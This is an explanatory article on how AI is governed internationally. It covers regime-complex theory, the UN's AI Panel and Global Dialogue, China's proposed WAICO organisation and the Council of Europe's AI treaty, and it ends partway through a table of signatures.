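# Layered international governance of AI: a global minimum, stricter regional rules and separate rules for military AI

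## How AI rules can be divided among several international bodies

The international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the collection of treaties, declarations, standards and organisations through which governments, companies and civil society try to steer AI across borders. It is broader than law, and Furendal and Lundgren (2026), in *Introduction to the Handbook on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, include informal norms, networks and practices in it. No single body is in charge. The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, and the United Nations runs a dialogue on AI that is open to all its members. Smaller groups of mostly wealthy states have written their own codes, and diplomats negotiate over AI weapons in different forums from those where they discuss AI in hiring or medicine. "Layered" governance means combining these efforts into a minimum that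 nearly all states accept, stricter rules in some regions, and separate rules for armed forces.

Most of this activity is recent. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites an inventory by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. The inventory lists 154 AI initiatives by national authorities and 166 by international organisations between 2015 and 2021. International organisations overtook national authorities in 2020. Tallberg and colleagues give two reasons for the shift. The effects of AI cross borders, so a state with lax rules may gain an edge (in weapons, for instance) and push its rivals to loosen theirs. The companies that build AI also work in many jurisdictions, which limits what any one government can do about them.

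### Regimes and regime complexes

Political scientists call the arrangements for one area of international affairs a *regime*. Stephen Krasner's 1982 article *Structural causes and regime consequences* gives the standard definition of a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which the expectations of states and other actors converge. In world trade, for example, the belief that freer trade makes countries richer is a principle, and the duty to treat all trading partners alike is a norm. A limit on the tariff for a particular good is a rule, and the process by which governments settle a dispute over that tariff is one of the procedures.

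Some subjects are governed by a *regime complex*, which Raustiala and Victor defined as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". The term dates from their 2004 paper, *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, which studied who may own seeds, plant extracts and plant genes. For most of history nobody owned plant genes, and states generally let others take small samples. During the twentieth century governments turned the genes into property under at least five international bodies and agreements, including a convention on plant breeders' rights, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the Convention on Biological Diversity and the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS. If a rainforest flower yields a cancer drug, the biodiversity convention promotes sharing the profits with the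 country where the flower grew, while TRIPS obliges states to protect the drug company's intellectual property. Different ministries negotiated the two agreements on different timetables, and states never agreed which should prevail in a conflict.

The most important word here is "nonhierarchical". Inside a country, a court, a legislature or an election can usually settle which of two conflicting rules wins. *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018) points out that between countries there are only rival claims to come first. Article 103 of the UN Charter places the Charter above other treaties, but the EU's Court of Justice insists that EU law and human rights obligations override conflicting international law. States have no agreed way to decide between the two claims.

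To manage overlap between agreements, negotiators write *savings clauses*, which separate one agreement from another so that developments in one forum do not affect the other. They also choose wording broad enough to allow several readings and leave the details to whoever carries out the agreement. Raustiala and Victor expected both practices to be common in regime complexes, because negotiators cannot renegotiate several sets of rules at once.

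They also expected *forum shopping*, in which a state picks the body most likely to give it the result it wants. A government that is losing an argument in one organisation can take the subject to another, or start a new one. It can also cite its obligations under one agreement as a reason not to do what another requires. Scholars disagree about who benefits. Alter and Raustiala point out that powerful states can more easily afford lawyers and delegations to many meetings, and they cite Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs, who argue that such states can also threaten to leave any venue that does not meet their demands. Other work they review, some of it Alter's own, finds that complexity also gives more influence to outside experts and the staff of international organisations. Companies do something similar when they shop for the rules they will have to obey, a practice that *Aiming for AI Interoperability*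 (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) calls regulatory venue shopping.

### Polycentric governance

*Polycentric governance* is an older idea, though writers on AI often use it as if it meant the same thing. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren applied it in 1961 to American metropolitan areas, where dozens of towns, counties and special districts supplied police, water and schools side by side. They argued, against reformers who saw this as a muddle and wanted a single metropolitan government, that formally independent decision-making centres can work as a system to the extent that they take account of one another by competing, signing contracts, cooperating or using a common mechanism to resolve disputes.

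Elinor Ostrom applied the idea to climate change in 2010. She argued that cities, regions and companies need not wait for a global treaty, because action on a smaller scale can build trust and show what works. She also listed the dangers, including inconsistent policies, free riding, and polluters moving to places with weaker rules.

A regime complex exists whenever several bodies, with no hierarchy among them, claim authority over the same subject, however poorly they cooperate. Calling the arrangement polycentric governance adds the claim that the bodies adjust to one another. Alter and Raustiala considered a proposal to make interaction part of the definition of a regime complex and rejected it. They consider overlapping authority sufficient, though they think it will lead to clashes.

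AI governance can therefore be a regime complex without being polycentric, and whether the bodies adjust to one another has to be checked case by case. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* gives the example of a reporting framework from the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, which can link up with the transparency obligations in the EU's AI Act. This is some sign of adjustment, but one such link is far from enough to make a system.

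### Floors, ceilings and legal force

A *global minimum* for AI would be a *floor*, the least that all or nearly all states must require. Regions could adopt stricter rules only if it was not also a *ceiling*. For example, if a national law sets a minimum wage of 10 an hour, a city may require employers to pay 12 unless the law also forbids cities to require more than 10, which would make it a ceiling too. TRIPS sets minimum standards of protection for intellectual property and lets its members go further, so it is a floor but not a ceiling.

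Rules differ in how firmly they bind, regardless of how strict they are. A state that ratifies a *treaty* is bound by it under international law, although the consequences of a breach depend on the treaty and on the other parties. A *declaration* is a political promise, and breaking it damages a government's reputation at most. *Technical standards*, usually written by specialised standards organisations, specify such things as how to test a system or document its risks. They are initially voluntary but can become compulsory when a law or contract refers to them.

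Lawyers call treaties and statutes hard law, and declarations, codes and guidelines soft law. Tallberg and colleagues treat the two as ends of a continuum. Faveri and colleagues class standards as soft law, and refer to a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. Chesterman (2026) writes in the essay *Architecture Without an Architect?* that international responses to AI remain "overwhelmingly non-binding".

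### Use, territory and membership

States divide the work of governing AI in three easily confused ways: by what the AI is for, where the rules apply, and who may join each body.

The division by use is between civilian and military AI. Chesterman notes that much of the discussion takes place in separate expert communities, and that the military one began seeking global regulation around 2009, years before most governments had any AI policy. The technology itself is harder to divide. A *dual-use system* serves both civilian and military purposes. For example, software that identifies objects in satellite images can count wheat fields or tanks. A *general-purpose model* is an AI model that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. A language model that summarises contracts for a law firm can also summarise intercepted messages for an army. (The term is narrower than "general-purpose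 technology", which Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, applies to AI as a whole, alongside the steam engine and electricity.) When rules depend on use, the same model can fall under different rules, or none, as its use changes.

AI rules can be divided by territory into global, regional and national rules. A body's territorial scope is separate from its membership, which may be open to every state or selective. A body can span several continents and still admit very few states.

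Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, sorted fifteen AI instruments and institutions by what a state needs to join: shared values, a certain level of capability, a place in the right region, or nothing beyond being a state. The classification is careful, but it confuses territory with membership by treating "regional" as an entry rule. It also puts the Council of Europe, a regional organisation, in the values group. The labels are useful as a rough guide, but Guey and colleagues did not test whether a second group of coders would assign the same ones.

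A few examples show how freely the three lines cross.

| Body or instrument | Use | Territory | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI | Civilian and military, in separate texts | Global | All UN members |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva | Military | Global | States that join the underlying convention |
| OECD AI principles | Mainly civilian | Several continents | Selective |
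| ASEAN guide on AI governance | Civilian | Southeast Asia | States of the region |
| NATO's work on AI | Military | Europe and North America | Selective |

Selective membership has left many states out of international AI initiatives. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI examined which states took part in the seven most important initiatives. Chesterman, the body's principal researcher at the time, reports that only the G7 members belonged to all seven and at least a hundred states belonged to none.

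Three of the selective forums come up often in writing on the subject. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich market economies, adopted voluntary AI principles in 2019 that cover all sectors. The G7 issued a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI in October 2023, as part of its Hiroshima process. The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris. They produce non-binding declarations, and by 2025 their emphasis had moved from safety towards promoting AI.

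### A map of the field

Researchers took up the idea of a regime complex for AI quite quickly. Tallberg and colleagues used it in 2023, although the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that few analysts had framed AI governance that way. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) called the existing complex "weak" and proposed strengthening it, taking one side in a long debate over whether AI needs a central institution. Geith's 2026 handbook chapter, *The AI governance regime complex*, compares AI with other problems that cross borders.

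Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg coded more than a hundred institutions for *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the first systematic map. Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, which seems to be an earlier version, describes a regime complex along four dimensions (scale, diversity, density and hierarchy) and uses a new dataset to follow AI institutions from 2015 to 2024. In this line of research, scale usually means the number of institutions, diversity how much they differ in kind, density how much they overlap or connect, and hierarchy whether any of them ranks above the rest.

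Guey and colleagues describe the field of AI governance as having no hierarchy, concentrated in Europe and only weakly differentiated by function. The lack of hierarchy makes it a regime complex in Raustiala and Victor's sense. The concentration in Europe is harder to interpret, since the number of institutions does not measure their influence. It does suggest a mismatch with where AI is developed, because many of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China.

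Weak differentiation by function is probably the most important of the three findings. Overlapping bodies can come to divide the work, with one writing standards, for example, and another monitoring compliance. Alter and Raustiala cite work by Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude on how competition between institutions sometimes produces this division. The map suggests that AI bodies have not yet divided the work this way and that many of them do much the same job. That makes forum shopping easier, since a state that dislikes one body can turn to a similar one.

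Guey and colleagues see two gaps in the map. It shows how institutions relate to one another but not what they value, so a forum built around human rights and one built around economic development can look alike. It also omits the newest bodies, including the organisation that China proposed in July 2025, because they appeared after its coverage ended.

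## The UN forum for civilian AI and China's proposed organisation

Two international efforts to govern civilian AI are open to all states. Either could therefore, in principle, produce a global minimum for AI, but neither has done so yet. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an annual meeting on AI governance and a panel of scientists to inform it. China proposed a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in July 2026.

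### What resolution 79/325 set up

In September 2024 the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised to set up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out the details of both bodies. The UN General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees are ineligible, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country.

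The Panel summarises existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. It writes one main report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add thematic briefs. It could report, for example, that a certain kind of system often gives wrong medical advice, but could not tell governments to ban that system. The resolution gives it no power to inspect companies or demand data from them.

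The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its mandate covers seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- gaps in capacity between countries
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the compatibility of different approaches to governance
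- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

For each Dialogue, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The Dialogue has no procedure for adopting rules. The closest it comes to a decision is that the co-chairs of the second meeting must consult governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas". These understandings will contribute to a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

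The resolution requires the UN Secretariat to support both bodies from existing resources. Any further funding depends on voluntary contributions, which must be made public.

### The exclusion of military AI

The first paragraph of the preamble limits the resolution, and the work of both new bodies, to "the non-military domain". It adds that they "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes".

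Negotiators widened this exclusion in stages. In the second draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the words "non-military domain" described only the Global Digital Compact. The third draft, from June 2025, applied them to the resolution itself. The fourth draft, dated 17 July, extended them to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, in almost the same words as the final text. This last change is probably the most important, because if the limit had applied only to the resolution, the Panel's scientists could have argued that they were free to study military uses in their reports.

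The drafts do not identify the governments that asked for these changes or give their reasons. One likely reason is that the General Assembly already deals with military AI in a separate series of resolutions, and some states wanted to keep the two discussions apart. The exclusion works like the savings clauses that Raustiala and Victor described. States with advanced armed forces also have an interest in keeping outside scientists away from their weapons, but the drafts contain no evidence that these states pressed for the exclusion.

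The resolution does not define "military purposes" or specify who decides in doubtful cases. Since the exclusion depends on purpose, the Panel can presumably study a general-purpose model but not an army's use of it.

### The first cycle

The Panel's members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026, and the Panel launched a preliminary report less than three months later, on 1 July, according to the United Nations' *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* page. The launch came just before the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, because the Panel must present its findings there.

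Most of the world's governments sent representatives, though the published attendance figures differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries.

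The co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They observed four areas of "emerging convergence", and an extract in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* suggests how general these are. One is that AI holds promise for sustainable development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and countries build capacity as well as gaining access. Another is that gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Few governments would dispute either statement, and neither requires them to do anything specific.

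Child protection was a more concrete theme. Joris de Mooij singles it out among the subjects that kept coming up, in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). It may be one of the easier places to start on a global minimum, since governments that disagree about free speech or surveillance can still agree that AI products should not harm children.

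De Mooij's later article for the Center on International Cooperation, *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), quotes the co-chairs as acknowledging that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". These are most of the issues governments would have to settle before they could write common rules. Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) contains recommendations from civil society coalitions for making the second Dialogue more inclusive and basing it more firmly on human rights.

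The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, appointed in October 2026, are the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea. They will then have about four months to turn any common understandings into usable material for the September review.

None of this yet amounts to a global minimum, because no text specifies what states must require. Two diplomats wrote the summary, and governments have not adopted it. The common understandings could become the first AI text from the Dialogue that governments agree to, but they cover "priority areas", which is closer to a list of things to govern than to a standard for governing them. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law, argues that the UN's initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and that nobody there is discussing a treaty (Magliveras, 2026). Binding regulation is a slightly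 stricter test than necessary, since a minimum could begin as a declaration, but the Dialogue has not produced a declaration either.

### The American objection

The United States rejects UN governance of AI on principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. The United States argues that AI will develop best if sovereign nations are free to choose their own rules, and that international bureaucracies would hold it back. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

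The American position had not always led to a vote, and in August 2025 the United States let resolution 79/325 pass without one, although it was willing to vote alone. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that at the same meeting the United States cast the only vote against an unrelated text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states.

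Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can bind a state or a company, so it is wrong to describe them as "central control". The objection is more plausible as a worry about what they might become. Common understandings agreed in 2027 could influence later declarations, which governments could then write into treaties or national laws.

Defenders of the UN process reply that its universality makes it legitimate. The co-chairs wrote that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The reply has some force because the selective initiatives have left out many states, which live with the effects of AI but had no part in writing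 the main voluntary codes.

De Mooij, who supports the process, points out, however, that the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes it hard for states to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. Inclusiveness also does not solve the problem of American refusal. A global minimum that the American government rejected would reach American AI companies mainly through the laws of other countries where they do business.

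### A coding of fifteen institutions

China's premier, Li Qiang, announced WAICO in July 2025 at the annual World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, where he also presented a thirteen-point action plan on global AI governance. The proposal followed China's 2023 declaration, the Global AI Governance Initiative.

In June 2026, before any state had signed an agreement, Guey and colleagues tried to establish where WAICO would fit among existing bodies. Besides the entry rules of their fifteen instruments and institutions, they coded three further things. *Breadth* runs from 0 for a small club to 1 for universal membership. *Formalisation* runs from 0 to 5, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. They also scored the emphasis that each founding text places on seven families of principles, as 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined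 five of them in an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index ranges from −2 to +3. A text that gave full weight to sovereignty and development, half weight each to rights and safety, and none to openness would score 2 − 1 = +1.

| Instrument or institution | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
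| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| African Union strategy | +1.5 | 0.33 | 2 |
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN Dialogue and Panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| OECD AI principles | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Guey and colleagues find that only WAICO and China's 2023 initiative combine universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. Western-led bodies tend to focus on rights and safety and to select their members. The African Union and the BRICS group of emerging economies share WAICO's priorities but do not have universal membership. Guey and colleagues conclude that a second centre of AI governance is forming.

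The index adds three families and subtracts two, so a text that gave full weight to all five would score +1 rather than 0. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, gets that score for its recommendation, and its membership is also universal. China's 2023 initiative scores +1.5, and half a point is the smallest step the coding allows. Whether WAICO's position was "empty" therefore depends on where one draws the line between +1 and +1.5. A text that strongly emphasises both rights and development can also get the same score as one that barely mentions either.

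Guey and colleagues consider the objection that they left out the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with universal membership that works to close the digital divide. They answer that the ITU is a technical agency and would sit near the centre of their map, which may be right, but they did not code it.

They also acknowledge that they scored WAICO from a founding statement and several of the others from negotiated legal texts, which tend to be narrower and more specific. They published the scores and the dataset for others to check. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, which does not make the scores wrong, but it would be useful for coders elsewhere to repeat the scoring.

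### WAICO after the signing

Much of the formalisation score is now out of date. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports that 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more states (Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

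WAICO therefore has a charter, and Magliveras goes through its main articles. Article 3 confines the organisation to civilian AI, as resolution 79/325 does for the UN bodies. It has two organs, a Council of member states that takes decisions and a Secretariat. The Council needs two-thirds of the members present and must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With all 29 original signatories as members, 20 would have to attend, and 14 votes would carry a decision if all 20 voted. (Magliveras puts the number at 13, which falls just short of two-thirds.)

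The agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that WAICO could begin work as a tiny organisation whose decisions depend on one or two governments. But the low threshold lets WAICO start early, and the problem would disappear if most signatories ratified quickly.

Thirty-seven states have signed WAICO's agreement, but a signature does not by itself make a state a member while the agreement is not yet in force. No ratifications seem to have been announced. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China, nonetheless lists all 37 as member states. It also notes that WAICO was still finalising its leadership and governance.

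WAICO has rules for raising money but, as far as is publicly known, no budget. Members will pay annual contributions on a scale used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which sorts countries into contribution classes. The Council may also accept money from companies, individuals, governments and international organisations, provided the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. WAICO would probably rise from 1 to at least 3 on Guey and colleagues' scale because of its charter, voting rules and defined membership. A working secretariat and an adopted budget would bring it to 5.

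Guey and colleagues made three predictions, and early evidence supports all of them, with some qualifications. They expected WAICO's members to be mainly developing countries. SESEC lists 16 member states in Asia (where it places Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean and three in Europe. The list does not include the United States, India, Japan or any EU member. They also expected WAICO to set no political conditions for entry. Article 10 opens membership to all states without listing criteria, although the Council must approve each application and could presumably refuse one.

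The third prediction was that there would be little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded in 2020 by mostly advanced economies that share democratic values. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to the Partnership and have also signed the WAICO agreement. Three out of 37 is a small overlap, but it shows that states need not choose between the two.

### What WAICO might do

WAICO's functions under the agreement include matching supply and demand for AI among members, building capacity, encouraging open-source development and coordinating governance rules and technical standards. None of the functions that Magliveras lists would let it check whether a member keeps its promises. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, proposed a much stronger WAICO, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance.

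China's offer to prospective members is largely practical. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports plans for some 5,000 training opportunities through cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). It also links WAICO's appeal to cheap Chinese open-weight models, which users can download and modify. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed restricting foreign downloads of some of these models, and such restrictions would make the offer less attractive.

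Experts disagree about how much WAICO will influence rules. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), published by CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, Michael Caster of the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 describes it as a parallel institution through which China can make state control of information seem normal. He thinks it could matter without replacing any existing forum, because its members could carry Chinese positions into more influential ones. CEIAS researcher Veronika Blablová sees it mostly as an umbrella for AI projects that China already runs with individual countries. She expects Chinese norms to spread more through infrastructure and models than through documents.

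The two views are partly compatible, since training courses can also spread ideas about regulation. The functions in the agreement fit Blablová's reading better for now. Caster's will be easier to test once WAICO has met and its members have had a chance to adopt common positions and repeat them at the UN.

### Two open bodies and a single minimum

WAICO and the UN process do not openly compete. One of WAICO's listed functions is to promote convergence with the UN's work on AI, and Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. American officials are more hostile to the UN process than Chinese officials. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) treats the summer's meetings in Geneva and Shanghai as part of a growing split between the two powers.

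The agendas also overlap a good deal. Both cover trustworthy AI, open-source development, help for countries with little capacity, and compatibility between national rules. Human rights, transparency and accountability are in the Dialogue's mandate but do not appear in Magliveras's list of WAICO's purposes and functions. A global minimum based only on what the two share might therefore cover the safety testing of AI products but leave out, for example, limits on police use of face recognition.

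WAICO's members could use it to prepare a common position for the UN. Guey and colleagues think this role, as a kind of caucus for developing countries, best fits the evidence. Thirty-seven states are about a fifth of the UN's membership, enough to have a real effect on the consultations before September 2027. The UN could then still set a single global minimum, but it would probably give more weight to development and sovereignty, and less to individual rights, than European governments want.

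A single global minimum would be harder to keep if WAICO wrote its own standards. Its Council can outvote a minority, while the co-chairs in New York have to find common understandings among governments with very different views, so WAICO might well finish first. A government that disliked the human rights language in a UN text could then present WAICO's standard as the global one. This would be the kind of forum shopping that Raustiala and Victor expected. WAICO's function of promoting convergence with the UN makes a clash between the two texts less likely, but there is no agreed rule for deciding which would prevail.

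This risk is fairly distant for now, since WAICO has not begun work and its power to bind members is unclear. The more immediate obstacle to a global minimum is the United States, which opposes the UN process and has not signed the WAICO agreement. A standard from either body would therefore lack the support of a government with authority over many of the leading AI companies.

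## The Council of Europe treaty: a minimum that parties may exceed

The Council of Europe has written binding rules for AI, while the UN Dialogue and WAICO, which are open to every state, have not yet set any. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. It calls the convention the first legally binding international treaty on the subject. The convention is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications and has only two. It is nonetheless the clearest attempt so far to write minimum rules for AI that are compatible with stricter regional law.

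### Who may join

The treaty is open for signature by the 46 members of the Council of Europe, the European Union and eleven non-members that helped negotiate it. Five of the eleven are in Latin America (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), and the others are the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See.

Any other state can join only after the treaty is in force, and only by invitation. Under Article 31, all parties must consent to the invitation. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the governments of the Council of Europe's members, must also approve it by a special majority that includes every party with a seat there. A single party can therefore keep a state out. If Ukraine ratified, for example, it could block Russia, which the Council of Europe expelled in 2022.

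The preamble refers to a "globally applicable legal framework", but also to cooperation with states that share the same values. The entry rules fit the second aim better. India or Nigeria could join the UN Dialogue now, but each would need a unanimous invitation to join this treaty. The treaty could become a minimum for a fairly large group of states, but making it a global one would take dozens of these invitations.

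### What parties must do

The Council of Europe treaty is a framework convention, so it sets out general duties and leaves the details to national law or later agreements. It covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, from their design to their retirement. Parties must take measures to protect equality, privacy and human dignity, and to ensure transparency and accountability.

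Some duties are more specific. If a system can significantly affect human rights, people must be able to get enough information to contest a decision based on it, and must have an authority to complain to. Each party must have procedures for identifying and reducing risks. It must also consider whether to ban or suspend certain uses, although the treaty itself bans none.

Much of the wording leaves governments room. Most articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state whose existing laws are good enough need not change them. In the explanatory report published with the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) adds that measures can include administrative guidance without legal force, and that the treaty is not meant to create new human rights. (The explanatory report is a guide to the text and not an authoritative interpretation.)

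Supervision is mostly national. Each party must have at least one independent body to oversee compliance, and must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining. The Conference can make non-binding recommendations on how to interpret the treaty. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and the treaty creates no court.

### The choice over private companies

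Under Article 3(1)(a), the treaty applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. It therefore still applies when a city hires a company to run its school admissions software.

For all other private activity, Article 3(1)(b) requires each party to address the risks, either by applying the treaty's main chapters to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must state its choice in a declaration when it signs or ratifies, and may change the declaration at any time.

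The Dutch government's Treaty Database, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, records declarations by Norway and the EU that they will apply the treaty's main chapters to private companies, and by Ukraine that it has chosen other measures. If a bank used AI to decide who gets a loan, Norway would have to make sure that rejected applicants could get the information and the complaints procedure that the treaty requires. Ukraine could instead rely on its consumer law or an industry code, for example, provided that it dealt with the risks. The Council of Europe's explanatory report confirms that these other measures may be voluntary. The drafters expected parties that choose this option to change their approach as their regulation of the private sector develops, but there is no deadline for doing so.

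### How the treaty fits with other rules

Article 22 leaves each party free to grant "a wider measure of protection" than the treaty requires. A country could, for example, give everyone the right to a new decision by a human official after AI has decided their case. Article 21 protects rights that people already have under national law or other international agreements, so a government cannot use the treaty as an excuse to weaken them.

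Article 27(1) lets parties keep applying agreements they have already made with each other on the same matters, including trade agreements. In doing so, they must respect the treaty's "object and purpose", meaning its central aims.

Under Article 27(2), parties that are EU members apply EU rules in their relations with one another. Other parties do the same to the extent that EU rules bind them, which matters for countries such as Norway and Iceland that take part in the EU's internal market without being members. EU rules must not undermine the treaty's object and purpose. The treaty also still applies in full between these countries and all other parties, so Switzerland, for instance, could hold the EU to every article.

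These savings clauses keep two agreements apart, but they also set out how the treaty fits with the EU's detailed AI law. The negotiators knew that law was coming and settled this in advance, which states never did for the agreements on plant genes.

### Defence and national security

The treaty treats defence and national security differently, in separate paragraphs. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the treaty entirely. The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work. The treaty's explanatory report notes that other international law still covers military AI.

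Under Article 3(2), a party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, but it may choose to. If it does not, the activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. The exemption covers companies as well as government agencies.

The treaty covers a dual-use system insofar as its intended uses are unrelated to national security. It also covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. For example, the treaty applies when police use face recognition to find a burglar, but a government can exempt an intelligence agency's use of the same software to follow a suspected spy. The treaty does not name anyone to decide doubtful cases, so each government will probably make the first decision itself.

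A third exclusion, in Article 3(3), covers research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

### An AI system for public benefits in an EU country

Suppose the treaty is in force and Spain's welfare agency uses an AI system to help decide who receives a benefit. The agency is a public authority, so Article 3(1)(a) applies. The explanatory report's list of uses that parties should consider includes distributing welfare benefits, and none of the exclusions applies.

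Under Article 27(2), the answer seems to be that Spain applies EU rules, although the clause literally covers only *parties* that are EU members, and Spain is not going to be a party. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the treaty overlaps so much with existing EU law that only the EU has the power to conclude it, so the EU joins in place of its 27 members. The Council of the European Union consists of ministers from the EU's member governments and is separate from the Council of Europe.

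Spain must still respect the treaty, because EU law binds member states to agreements that the EU concludes. The decision also requires the EU to implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The agency therefore follows EU rules on data protection and discrimination, as well as the AI Act, which sets detailed requirements for systems that assess eligibility for public benefits.

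The agency can obey both sets of rules. The treaty requires that applicants can get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to an authority. If EU law also requires the agency to test the system in a particular way, Article 22 permits the stricter rule. A problem would arise only if EU law gave applicants less protection than the treaty does. The EU would then be breaching its obligations to the other parties and would have to correct its rules.

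Spain would have less flexibility if it wanted to be stricter than the EU. The Council of the European Union describes the AI Act's rules as "generally based on full harmonisation", which means that member states usually cannot add their own requirements on matters the rules cover. Article 22 would not help Spain, since it only prevents the treaty from blocking stricter rules and does not override EU law, which would still set the maximum on many questions.

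If the United Kingdom ratified the treaty, a British welfare agency's position would be simpler, because Britain would have to meet the treaty's requirements through its own law rather than through EU rules.

### Signatures and ratifications

Albania signed the treaty on 15 June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). No others seem to have signed since.

| Group | Entitled to sign | Signed | Ratified |
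|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members outside the EU | 19 | 15 | Bosnia and Herzegovina |
| European Union, on behalf of its 27 members | 1 | 1 | European Union |
| Non-members that took part in the negotiations | 11 | 5 | None |

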